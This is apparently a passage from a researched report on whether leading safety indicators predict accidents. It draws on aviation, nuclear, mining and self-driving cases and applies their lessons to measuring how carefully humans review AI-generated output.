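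A fairer test is whether someone could have seen the danger with the information available beforehand. For Challenger, this was partly possible. On the night before the launch, engineers compared temperatures only for the flights that had seal damage and found no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the loss added the undamaged flights, using figures NASA already had. Seals had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. A better analysis would have made the warning much harder to dismiss, so normalisation was only part of the problem.

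The heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside are an even better test, because the warning was in writing 12 years before the accident. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recalls a study she delivered to NASA in 1990. She put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, using the number of tiles that technicians had found to be badly glued as her warning sign. NASA apparently thought this too high, since flights had continued without losing tiles. A contractor redid the analysis using tiles actually lost in flight as the warning sign. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, so the calculated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

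Changing the indicator made the warning smaller, so nobody at NASA had to ignore it. Paté-Cornell is defending her own work here, and the debris that doomed Columbia in 2003 seems to have struck a type of wing-edge panel that her study had mostly left out. NASA had also followed some of her advice, raising technicians' pay and using her map of the riskiest tiles to plan inspections. Even so, the contractor replaced a fairly common sign of weakness with a very rare one, and the count of a rare event will nearly always look reassuring early on.

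### Uber's unwatched recordings

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften it.

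Uber had a camera pointing at the operator in every test car, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. They usually looked only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept no record of checks that found nothing, so it could not work out how common the problem was.

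The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, had no reprimands, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. That autumn Uber also stopped putting a second person in each car, which removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone.

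This supports the sceptics on one point, since Uber had the evidence and more cameras would not have helped. But the recordings were rarely explained away, because hardly anyone watched them. Uber lacked a violation rate. Supervisors could have calculated one by watching a random hour from every operator each month and counting all the results, and then checked whether it rose after the second person left the car. They seem to have treated the 18 cases only as misconduct by 18 people, when the cases were also evidence that a safeguard was weak.

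After the crash, Uber put the second person back. It also installed cameras with software that detects when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds, alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Years of close encounters near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a published route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot altitude limit would nominally have been about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane when over the river's east bank, and the gap would have been smaller further out over the water.

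The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how much evidence of the danger existed before the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control.

| Record | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data on airliners and helicopters near the airport | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
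| Radar data for two of the helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters |
| The FAA's automatic risk screening | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 encounters flagged for review |
| Helicopter heights on the stretch of route where the collision happened | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights above the limit at least once |

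Much of this data had not been analysed. The FAA had not used its radar records to track close encounters or helicopters flying too high. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The airline could not see the radar data. FAA staff did review the 874 flagged encounters, but they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule rather than how close the aircraft had come to colliding. They classed none of the encounters as a near collision.

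In 2013 a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area, and a group of air traffic controllers at the airport then proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. They made more proposals in later years. Managers turned the proposals down, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" were for aircraft moving on the ground. Meanwhile the controllers coped with heavy traffic through what their operations manager called "making it work", which the NTSB concluded had become normal.

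Sceptics find it most telling that the people closest to the work had identified the right place and a workable remedy more than a decade earlier. Their managers could have learned little more from any indicator. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists both the FAA's failure to review the available data and its failure to act on recommendations.

Hindsight makes the records look clearer than they were. The radar counts don't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart on purpose, and the 15,214 encounters came from more than 944,000 flights. Another indicator was reassuring, because the airliners' collision-avoidance system, TCAS, ordered pilots near Reagan to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so a manager would have had good reason to send investigators elsewhere.

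But TCAS does not give those orders to an aeroplane descending below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms near the ground. The low rate therefore did not cover the last part of the approach, where the collision happened, so measurement was part of the problem. The FAA needed a count of close encounters at every height, and it had the radar data to make one.

### When a measure becomes the goal

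In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An indicator usually tracks safety because of how people behave when they aren't rewarded for the number. For example, careful reviewers take longer, so review time partly indicates how careful they are. Once managers reward long reviews, a reviewer can also earn the reward by leaving the review open on screen without reading it.

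People can also meet a target honestly while neglecting work that has no target. In a study by He and colleagues, engineers met their target for merged pull requests, but the share that got a written comment from a person, which had no target, fell.

Staff can game all four candidate measures of human review. In the month described earlier, the payments company released 400 changes, 40 of them unread. Suppose managers tie bonuses to four targets: an acceptance rate of no more than 85%, an average review of at least 45 minutes, no unverified handoffs and no workarounds. Staff could meet these targets by opening each of the 40 changes before release, scrolling occasionally for 45 minutes while doing something else, renaming a variable in six of them, and approving all 40.

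| Measure | Before | After | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 306 ÷ 360 = 85% | 340 ÷ 400 = 85% | Made trivial edits to six changes |
| Review time | 270 hours ÷ 360 = 45 minutes | 300 hours ÷ 400 = 45 minutes | Scrolled without reading |
| Unverified handoff rate | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% | 0% | Clicked "approve" on every change |
| Workaround rate | 6 ÷ 366 = 1.6% | 0% | Did the same for the six that had skipped a required review |

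The company meets every target but catches no more errors than before. Managers could also meet targets with less effort by exempting the kinds of change involved in workarounds from review, so that they no longer count as workarounds. If managers wanted to show that the AI performs well, they might reward a high acceptance rate, which could lead reviewers to correct less.

### California's disengagement reports

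Self-driving cars provide a close real-world example, because the measure involved resembled an override rate. California used to require companies testing these cars to report every "disengagement" each year. A disengagement was any time the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The reports were public, and journalists used them to rank companies.

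A company could improve its ranking without improving its cars. In *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, a press item from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he would do this by driving plenty of easy motorway miles in California and doing his real testing in another state. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, said that companies were choosing easier places for tests and demonstrations to keep their numbers down, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users. The ranking also gave companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, even though test drivers should be cautious.

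Other companies also disliked the reports. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, cites Waymo's complaint that the figures gave no relevant insight into its technology. These critics all had an interest in escaping an unflattering statistic. Smith described what a company could do, and Vogt gave an insider's opinion of his rivals. Neither measured how much companies gamed the figures, so the case is good evidence of a bad incentive but weaker evidence of its effects.

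California has now dropped the requirement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that under rules of 28 April 2026 companies report four other things:

- occasions when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it
- hard braking during tests, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more
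- system failures that made a test driver take over
- total miles driven

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures, but it does not mention gaming.

The new measures are more specific but still subject to Goodhart's law. Hard braking counts only above a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, so a company could tune its cars to brake at 4.9, even when harder braking would be safer. Someone at the company also has to decide whether a takeover followed a system failure or was a precaution. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, but they may include cases where an experienced driver sensed trouble before the system did.

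### Keeping a warning useful

Leveson recommends deciding how to respond to a warning before it comes, so that it is harder to explain away. With Uber's new cameras, for example, the report goes to a supervisor whether or not anyone is already suspicious. But a written rule is easy to neglect. The FAA's orders required a yearly review of helicopter route charts, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done these reviews for Washington. Someone therefore has to check that the agreed response happens.

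People also have to be able to keep up the response, which depends heavily on the alarm threshold. In the Reagan data, counting every encounter within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically would have produced about 390 alarms a month. Counting only those within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically would have produced about two, few enough to investigate each one properly.

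Another response is to give the measure to outsiders, who have less reason to see the local way of working as normal. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell the operators involved. There is some evidence that telling operators helps. Helicopter operators around Washington mostly did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out. But California's disengagement reports went to a regulator and were public, and publication led companies to compete over the numbers.

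The difference may lie in how much a bad figure can harm the person who reports it. Paté-Cornell describes an Australian system in which anaesthetists report, with complete anonymity, problems that occur during operations. They use it widely, and her team drew on its data to study how accidents under anaesthesia begin. But nobody can use anonymous reports to hold a particular doctor or hospital to account. An organisation may therefore need to learn from one set of figures and base bonuses on another.

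Reading several measures together makes gaming somewhat harder. Staff at the payments company could still satisfy all four targets at once because they filled in the logs behind every figure themselves, though the pretence would take them 30 hours. It is much harder to satisfy a measure they do not control, such as the share of approvals that hold up when an engineer from another team rereads a random sample. Near Reagan, comparing measures would have helped by raising the question of why an airport with so many close encounters on radar had so few collision warnings in the cockpit.

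Warnings do sometimes lead to action in time. Paté-Cornell also reports that her students analysed a major airline's maintenance records. Rare maintenance errors sometimes caused the flaps and slats on the front edge of the wing to drop on one side during flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. The students calculated how likely it was to happen during take-off, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

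Nobody can prove that this prevented a crash, and the same is true of any warning that works. Accident investigators write long reports about warnings that organisations ignored, while a warning that somebody heeded may leave only a revised maintenance manual. Evidence from disasters therefore makes organisations look worse at responding to warnings than they are, though we cannot tell from it how much worse.

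## Whether leading indicators have predicted accidents

One way to test an indicator is to record it at many sites and see whether the sites with bad readings later have more accidents. This is a fairer test than looking back at disasters, and researchers in older industries have tried it many times. They have found indicators that predict ordinary injuries fairly well, but they have had much less success predicting disasters, partly because disasters are so rare.

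### Too few accidents to count

If 50 chemical plants each have a 2% chance of a major accident in any year, the expected number of accidents over five years is 50 × 5 × 0.02 = 5. An indicator that gave a bad reading for half of those plant-years would have a perfect record if all five accidents happened in that half. An indicator no better than a coin toss would match that record one time in 32, since (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If researchers tried 12 unrelated, worthless indicators, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be about one in three.

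A good indicator can also look worthless. If a bad reading doubles the risk, two-thirds of accidents should follow bad readings, but the chance that all of five accidents do so is only (2/3)⁵, or 13%. Four out of five would be weak evidence, because coin tosses would do at least that well 19% of the time, and the usual standard is less than 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk by that standard, researchers would need about 60 accidents, which means following 600 plants for five years.

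Very safe industries are even harder to study. Barnett (2020) reports in *Aviation Safety* that more than four billion passengers took scheduled flights in 2017 and eight of them died in accidents, and warns that such small tolls swing widely from year to year. Acting on warnings also removes the evidence that they were right, because a bad reading that leads to a timely repair will look like a false alarm.

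Most researchers have therefore counted something more common, such as injuries or small leaks. This gives them enough events to analyse, but a measure that predicts sprained ankles may not predict explosions.

### Forty-eight studies, mostly of injuries

The widest survey of this research is *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), written for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. It screened 4,339 records published since 2010 and found 48 studies that compared a leading indicator with a measure of harm. In 27 of them, at least some of the indicators were associated with better outcomes. Twenty had unclear results, and one found no effect.

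The studies behind this favourable count are weak. All 48 were observational, so none could show that improving an indicator made anybody safer. Seventeen were cross-sectional, so they did not follow sites over time. The reviewers judged 41 of the 48 to be at moderate or high risk of bias. All 15 studies of a new guideline, tool or process reported an improvement, but only three reported whether it was statistically significant. Twenty-five studies counted injuries and only five counted deaths.

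The reviewers were concerned that they had missed favourable results in companies' private files. Unfavourable results seem at least as likely to be missing, since a company whose new safety programme achieved nothing has little reason to publish that. For now, the reviewers think indicators may be most valuable when an organisation designs them around its own main safeguards, which is close to HSE's method.

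Many of the studies are very small. The National Academies' *Tracking Safety Leading Indicators to Improve DOT Employee Safety Performance* (2025) describes one that covered three building projects. At the worst of them, the injury rate fell from 18 to 10 per million hours within two months, and the researchers credited a new full-time safety manager. On a site that works 100,000 hours a month, that is a drop from about two injuries a month to one. *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019) concludes that studies covering many employers are more likely to have enough data to show a connection, though a single employer can at least follow its own trend.

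*Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (Salas and Hallowell, 2016), one of the larger studies, gives much better evidence. It used more than 60,000 data points from 261 oil and gas contractors to build a statistical model of each contractor's injuries. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.73 for injury rates and 0.53 for severity rates, where 1 would be perfect. The model also fitted data that had not been used to build it. In construction, *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Alruqi and Hallowell as evidence that frequent inspections and pre-job safety briefings are stable predictors of injury rates.

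Leading indicators can therefore predict some outcomes, but Salas and Hallowell had the most success predicting the recordable injury rate, which counts injuries that need more than first aid. Minor injuries make up most of that rate, as they did the rate BP found reassuring before the Texas City explosion.

### A survey at 62 chemical sites

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied incidents closer to the accidents that matter in process safety. In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational company rated their agreement with 12 statements measuring safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how seriously their workplace treats safety. The researchers compared each site's answers with its spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after.

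Sites where employees agreed that "we do a good job of routine housekeeping" had fewer small fires in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer mid-sized spills and releases (−0.42). Sites where employees said managers corrected safety problems promptly also had fewer of both. The other ten statements did not significantly predict anything. They included the ones that sound most relevant to a major accident, such as whether operators could shut down equipment when a safety device failed.

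Combining 12 statements, three types of incident and four levels of severity gave 144 forward-looking correlations, of which five were significant. About seven would be expected by chance if none of the statements had predictive value. However, two correlations as strong as those for housekeeping would rarely occur by chance, so that result is probably real. Tidy sites may be those where people notice leaks, or where managers are willing to spend money on upkeep.

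The company also recorded a more severe category of incident, which included property damage above $150,000. Payne and colleagues left these incidents out because they were too rare to analyse. Even with 62 sites and nearly 8,000 employees, they could not test whether the survey predicted the most severe accidents.

### When the accident comes first

The same survey answers were about as closely related to incidents in the year before the survey as to those in the year after, although ten results were significant for the year before and only five for the year after. People who have just seen a fire are likely to think less of their site's safety, so low scores may result from past accidents as well as predict future ones.

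Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, describe two other studies with this pattern. In one, which covered 28 offshore oil and gas installations and 2,188 workers, safety climate predicted incidents over the next 12 months, and incidents over the previous 12 months predicted safety climate. In the other, Lingard and colleagues (2017) followed a single infrastructure project for five years. The numbers of safety meetings, observations of workers' behaviour and audit results predicted later injury rates, but injury rates also predicted later changes in how often meetings, audits and observations took place.

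Reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, can make a useless activity look effective or harmful. Suppose 100 identical building sites each have a 10% chance of an accident in any year, and safety meetings make no difference. Ten sites have an accident in the first year and respond by doubling their meetings. In the second year, one of those ten sites and nine of the other 90 have an accident.

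The managers of the ten sites see accidents fall from ten to one after they hold more meetings, and conclude that meetings prevent accidents. A researcher who adds up both years finds 11 accidents at those ten sites and nine at the other 90, which makes meetings seem dangerous.

A study gives better evidence of prediction if it measures the indicator before the harm and allows for each site's earlier accidents. It also matters whether the study follows one organisation over time or compares many. Bayona and colleagues found that firms with more past injuries had worse safety briefings and fewer physical safeguards, and thought this challenged Lingard's findings. I expect both sets of findings are true, because a firm whose briefings are generally poor may still hold more of them for a while after somebody gets hurt.

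### From injuries to deaths

The mining study by Yorio and colleagues is one of the few large enough to use deaths as the outcome. It covered 24,910 US mines from 2006 to 2017, with 469 deaths in 413 fatal events. It compared each mine's injuries and near misses in one year with whether anyone died there the next year, adjusting for hours worked.

| Reported in one year | Change in the odds of a fatal event the next year, for each extra report |
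|---|---|
| Near miss | 3% higher |
| Injury with no lost or restricted days | 4% higher |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 2% higher |
| Permanently disabling injury | No significant change |

These effects are real but small. If a mine has a one-in-500 chance of a fatal event next year, ten extra near misses raise it to about one in 370. A regulator who inspected every mine with ten extra near misses would rarely find one that was about to have a fatal event. The model also did not adjust for the type of mine. Underground coal mines are likely to have more roof falls and more deaths than gravel pits, so some of the association may reflect differences between types of mine. It would then be a poor guide to whether a particular mine is becoming more dangerous.

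Near misses are the most dependable of the four indicators. An earlier study of an overlapping set of mines, covering 2000 to 2012, also found that near misses predicted deaths, but it got the opposite results for the three kinds of injury. It makes sense that near misses predict deaths, because US mines have to report specific events that can kill miners, including roof falls, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment. Reverse causation appears here too, since near-miss reports were 67% higher in the year after a fatal event. Some of that rise probably reflects greater willingness to report.

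Yorio and colleagues also cite an analysis of 23,000 serious accidents by Linda Bellamy (2015), which concluded that minor accidents reveal the causes of severe ones only within the same type of hazard. For example, fatal falls from scaffolding can be prevented by studying near falls, but not by studying cut fingers. In some industries, fewer minor accidents even go with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues report construction research which found that pushing already low injury numbers towards zero made deaths more likely, possibly because workers under that pressure hide problems. In most US states, high death rates went with low rates of non-fatal injury, and vice versa.

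### Counting the safeguards

In a study published in June 2026, Bayona and colleagues asked whether firms could predict serious injuries and deaths by checking the safeguards against the hazards most likely to kill. Trained assessors watched crews at work at 31 utility and construction firms and listed every hazard above 1,500 joules of energy, such as a suspended load or a drop of more than four feet. They recorded whether each hazard had a direct control, meaning a safeguard, such as a physical barrier, that is aimed at that hazard and still works if somebody makes an unrelated mistake. On average, firms had direct controls for about half of the hazards.

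Each extra percentage point was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths over the next four months, although the plausible range was from almost nothing to about 6%. Supporters of tracking each safeguard have lacked results of this sort. The measure resembles the one HSE prefers for hoses and valves.

The assessors also scored safety briefings on 15 points, such as whether the crew discussed a control for every hazard. Better briefings were associated with more direct controls, but each extra percentage point in the briefing score was also associated with about 7% more serious injuries and deaths. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with formal briefings report serious injuries more fully. That may be right, but researchers could use the same argument to dismiss almost any unwelcome result.

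The number of accidents is also small for such a firm conclusion. The companies worked 361 million hours over the 22 months of the study and recorded 106 serious injuries and deaths. If these were spread evenly, only about 19 fell in the four months that the researchers were trying to predict, so a few injuries at one large company could have changed the results for both measures. Bayona and colleagues call their measure of controls a strong predictor, but I think it is only a promising one that should be tested again with more companies and a longer follow-up.

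### Airlines with more incidents

Airlines record a great many incidents, and it would be useful if a high count revealed which airline was heading for a crash. The figures in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, suggest that it does not. They measured an airline's death risk as

Q = V/N

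where N is the number of flights and V adds up the share of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills everybody adds 1 to V and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. Q is then the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will be killed.

Barnett and Wang compared this risk with the rate of non-fatal events at major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
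|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, whereas a useful warning sign would have a positive one. Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks, and leaving out the minor events made the measure worse, as Barnett (1997) pointed out in *Up Where We Belong?*. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled while the death risk fell by two-thirds.

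Airlines that encourage staff to report problems will have more incidents on file, and may be safer because of that encouragement rather than because incidents make flying safer. An airline's death risk also depends heavily on luck. From 1987 to 1996, the large established US airlines made 44.7 million domestic flights and had 15 accidents in which passengers died. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others combined. If all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been an 11% chance of the unluckiest having so large a share. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

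If ten years of crashes cannot show which airline is most dangerous, even a perfect measure of danger would correlate poorly with the crash record. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that incidents have no predictive value, though they are a good reason not to rank airlines by incident counts. Barnett and Wang still want safety staff to investigate each incident to prevent another like it, which can be worthwhile even if incident counts predict nothing.

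### A reactor with only green ratings

The clearest case of official indicators missing serious decay is in nuclear power. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained there, which was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. The core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed.

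The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates plants using its own inspections and the performance indicators that operators report, such as failures of important systems, unplanned power changes and coolant leakage. Ratings run from green, which means acceptable performance, through white and yellow to red. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that Davis-Besse received only green ratings from the start of this system in April 2000 until the cavity was discovered.

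Yet there were signs of trouble in the plant's own records, and NRC inspectors knew about them.

| Sign | Before the trouble | From late 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from unidentified sources | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, even after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning of the air coolers | Seldom necessary | 28 times by May 2001 |
| Filters on the radiation monitors | Changed monthly | Changed weekly, and at times daily |
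| Rust particles on those filters | None reported | Found from May 1999 |

The leakage indicator stayed green because leakage never came near the regulator's limit of one gallon a minute. But leakage had risen to at least two and a half times the plant's earlier level, and a cumulative-sum chart with a fixed baseline would probably have given an alarm. A lower limit might not have been enough. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* notes tests in which boric acid corroded steel at about four inches a year, with leaks too small for the plants' instruments to measure directly.

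The task force concluded that most of the signs revealed little individually, and that nobody had put them together. Each one had a plausible explanation. A faulty relief valve, for example, accounted for much of the early leakage and hid the leak in the lid, and cleaning the coolers became routine maintenance. The good ratings also did harm, because the NRC gave less attention to plants it considered good performers. GAO added that neither the indicators nor the inspections directly assessed the plant's safety culture, and investigators later found that managers had put production first.

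Plants produce several hundred problem reports a month, so these signs were easy to miss at the time. It is also impossible to tell from a single case how many other reactors had clogged filters and a sound lid. But the case shows that a plant can decay seriously while all its indicators are green, and that a measure can be accurate and well within its limit and still give false reassurance.

### What carries over to AI review

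Organisations that review AI output have far more events to count than a refinery or an airline. Suppose careful reviewers miss 10% of wrong outputs and hurried reviewers miss 20%. An organisation would need about 200 wrong outputs in each group, or 400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The payments company, with eight serious errors a month, would need more than four years to collect that many, and the team with 20 wrong outputs a week would need 20 weeks. A company with 7,000 changes a month, like the one He and colleagues studied, would need less than three months if 2% of its changes were wrong.

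This assumes that audits or dependable later tests eventually find the errors that reviewers missed. Even so, a large software company could find out within one quarter whether short reviews let more errors through. The retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose would do much of this checking. Older industries have rarely been able to test their own safeguards this way.

Reverse causation would still be a problem. After a bad release, managers often tell reviewers to slow down, so longer reviews could coincide with more errors even if they catch more of them. As well as comparing similar changes, the company would have to record whether reviewers slowed down before or after the errors were discovered.

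The payments company would also have to choose carefully which errors to count. Most escaped errors are trivial, and a count that combines misspelt headings with faulty payments would repeat BP's mistake. If Bellamy's finding applies to software, the company should count errors that could charge customers twice, including those that a later test caught. These errors will be rarer, so the company will wait longer for a result, but the result will be much more relevant to the accident it fears.

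The large numbers can also be misleading. The mining study covered thousands of mines, and a roof fall in one did not make a roof fall in another more likely. But if the same AI model writes 7,000 changes in a month, many of them may share its weaknesses, and a new version can alter those weaknesses all at once. The changes are therefore more like repeated observations of one mine than observations of 7,000 separate mines. They can show how well reviewers handle the current model's ordinary errors, but a company needs records from several models or versions to learn whether its indicators would warn of a bad model.

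## What acceptance rates and review times can show

An organisation can't test whether hurried reviews let more errors through unless it has a reliable way to find those errors later. Many don't, and their managers see only an acceptance rate and an average review time. Both figures change when reviewers become careless, but they also change when the AI improves, the queue gets longer or the work gets easier. Managers who rely on these figures need to know which of these explanations they can rule out.

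### One override rate, two explanations

Let p be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers mistakenly reject or change. Reviewers rightly override a share pd of all outputs and wrongly override a share (1 − p)f, so

override rate = pd + (1 − p)f

The share of outputs that are wrong and get past them is

escaped errors = p(1 − d)

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs a month and overrides 98 of them. Six months later it overrides 51, and its acceptance rate has risen from 90% to 95%. The table gives two explanations.

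| | At the start | Better AI | Weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (p) | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Correct outputs rejected (f) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides of wrong outputs | 80 | 32 | 33 |
| Overrides of correct outputs | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| All overrides | 98 | 51 | 51 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 8 | 67 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but escaped errors fall by more than half in one and more than triple in the other. Many other combinations would produce the same rate. If f stays at 2%, 51 overrides could mean that the AI is wrong 3.2% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 20% of the time and about 165 errors escape. To distinguish between these cases, the manager needs at least one more number than the log provides.

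A steady override rate can also hide a decline in detection. If reviewers' detection rate falls from 80% to 60% while they start rejecting 4.2% of correct outputs, they still override 98 outputs but miss 40 errors. This could happen if tired reviewers object to wording and layout, which are easy to judge, and stop following the logic.

Checking can also weaken as the AI improves. Naito notes that people are especially likely to miss rare errors. If the AI's error rate falls to 4% and reviewers therefore catch only 50% of errors, the team makes 39 overrides and 20 errors escape, as many as at the start. If the team also doubles its output because the AI seems reliable, 40 escape. The organisation would not notice, because it sees and learns from only the errors that reviewers catch.

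To tell whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have become careless, the manager could ask an expert to reread a sample of approved outputs. If the AI had improved, 8 of the 949 approved outputs would be wrong (0.8%), compared with 67 (7%) if the reviewers had become careless. In a sample of 100, the expert would expect to find about one error in the first case and seven in the second. Checking whether the overrides were justified would not help here, because about 63% of them would be justified in the first case and about 65% in the second.

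### Reviewers who approve more with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem in AI-written code. It uses records from the first seven months of 2025 on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The sample was 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total. The researchers compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

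| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's record shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The change also varied between reviewers, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

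Many reviewers in this study left comments without giving a verdict, so the approval rate is not quite an acceptance rate. Requests for changes are closer to overrides, and they halved. Under the formula, either the agents made about half as many mistakes, or reviewers caught about half as large a share of them, or both fell by smaller amounts.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have seen good results and sensibly decided to trust the agents more. They may have approved more to keep up with a growing backlog. Or they may have got into the habit of approving with little inspection. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments and those whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most.

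The comments are weaker evidence than they seem. Reviewers usually comment on code when they find something wrong with it, so a better agent would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if everybody read as carefully as before.

For comparison, the study also includes reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and people's code 37.8% of the time. By June, they approved agents' code about 10 percentage points more often than people's, so they had not simply become more lenient about all code. But the same pattern would appear if agents' code had improved and people's had not, and all four main agents received updates during the period.

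A better argument for habit is that approval tracked how many agent pull requests a person had already reviewed, and had little to do with the date. A new model reaches all reviewers on the same day, whatever their experience, so if better models were the cause, approval should have tracked the date. This argument is not conclusive, because a person's experience grows as time passes, and the two are hard to separate when some reviewers had only ten reviews. People who work with an agent may also learn which tasks it handles well, which would lower its error rate on their projects as they gained experience.

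Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they say that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. They show that reviewers' behaviour changed and that code size did not cause the change, since the median pull request stayed about the same size. Weaker checking remains a plausible explanation both for this change and for the silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied, but the logs from either study are not enough to confirm it.

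### When most overrides are right

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and possible harmful drug interactions. Doctors commonly override most of these warnings, often with good reason. The interaction may be trivial, or the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years.

The formula applies here if a "wrong" output is a warning that did not deserve attention. Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 warnings a week and only 100 of them matter. Doctors dismiss 95% of the 900 useless ones, which is 855, and 30% of the important ones, which is 30, so their override rate is 88.5%. Nearly all of these overrides are correct, so the high rate mostly reflects how poor the warnings are, even though it looks as if doctors ignore the system.

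The danger in this example comes from f, because each week doctors dismiss important warnings about 30 patients. Those 30 are hard to see among 885 overrides. A target for fewer overrides could make doctors accept useless warnings without helping these patients. If the hospital removed 800 of the useless warnings, doctors would have 200 left to read. They would probably dismiss fewer of the important ones, although their override rate would still be above 50%.

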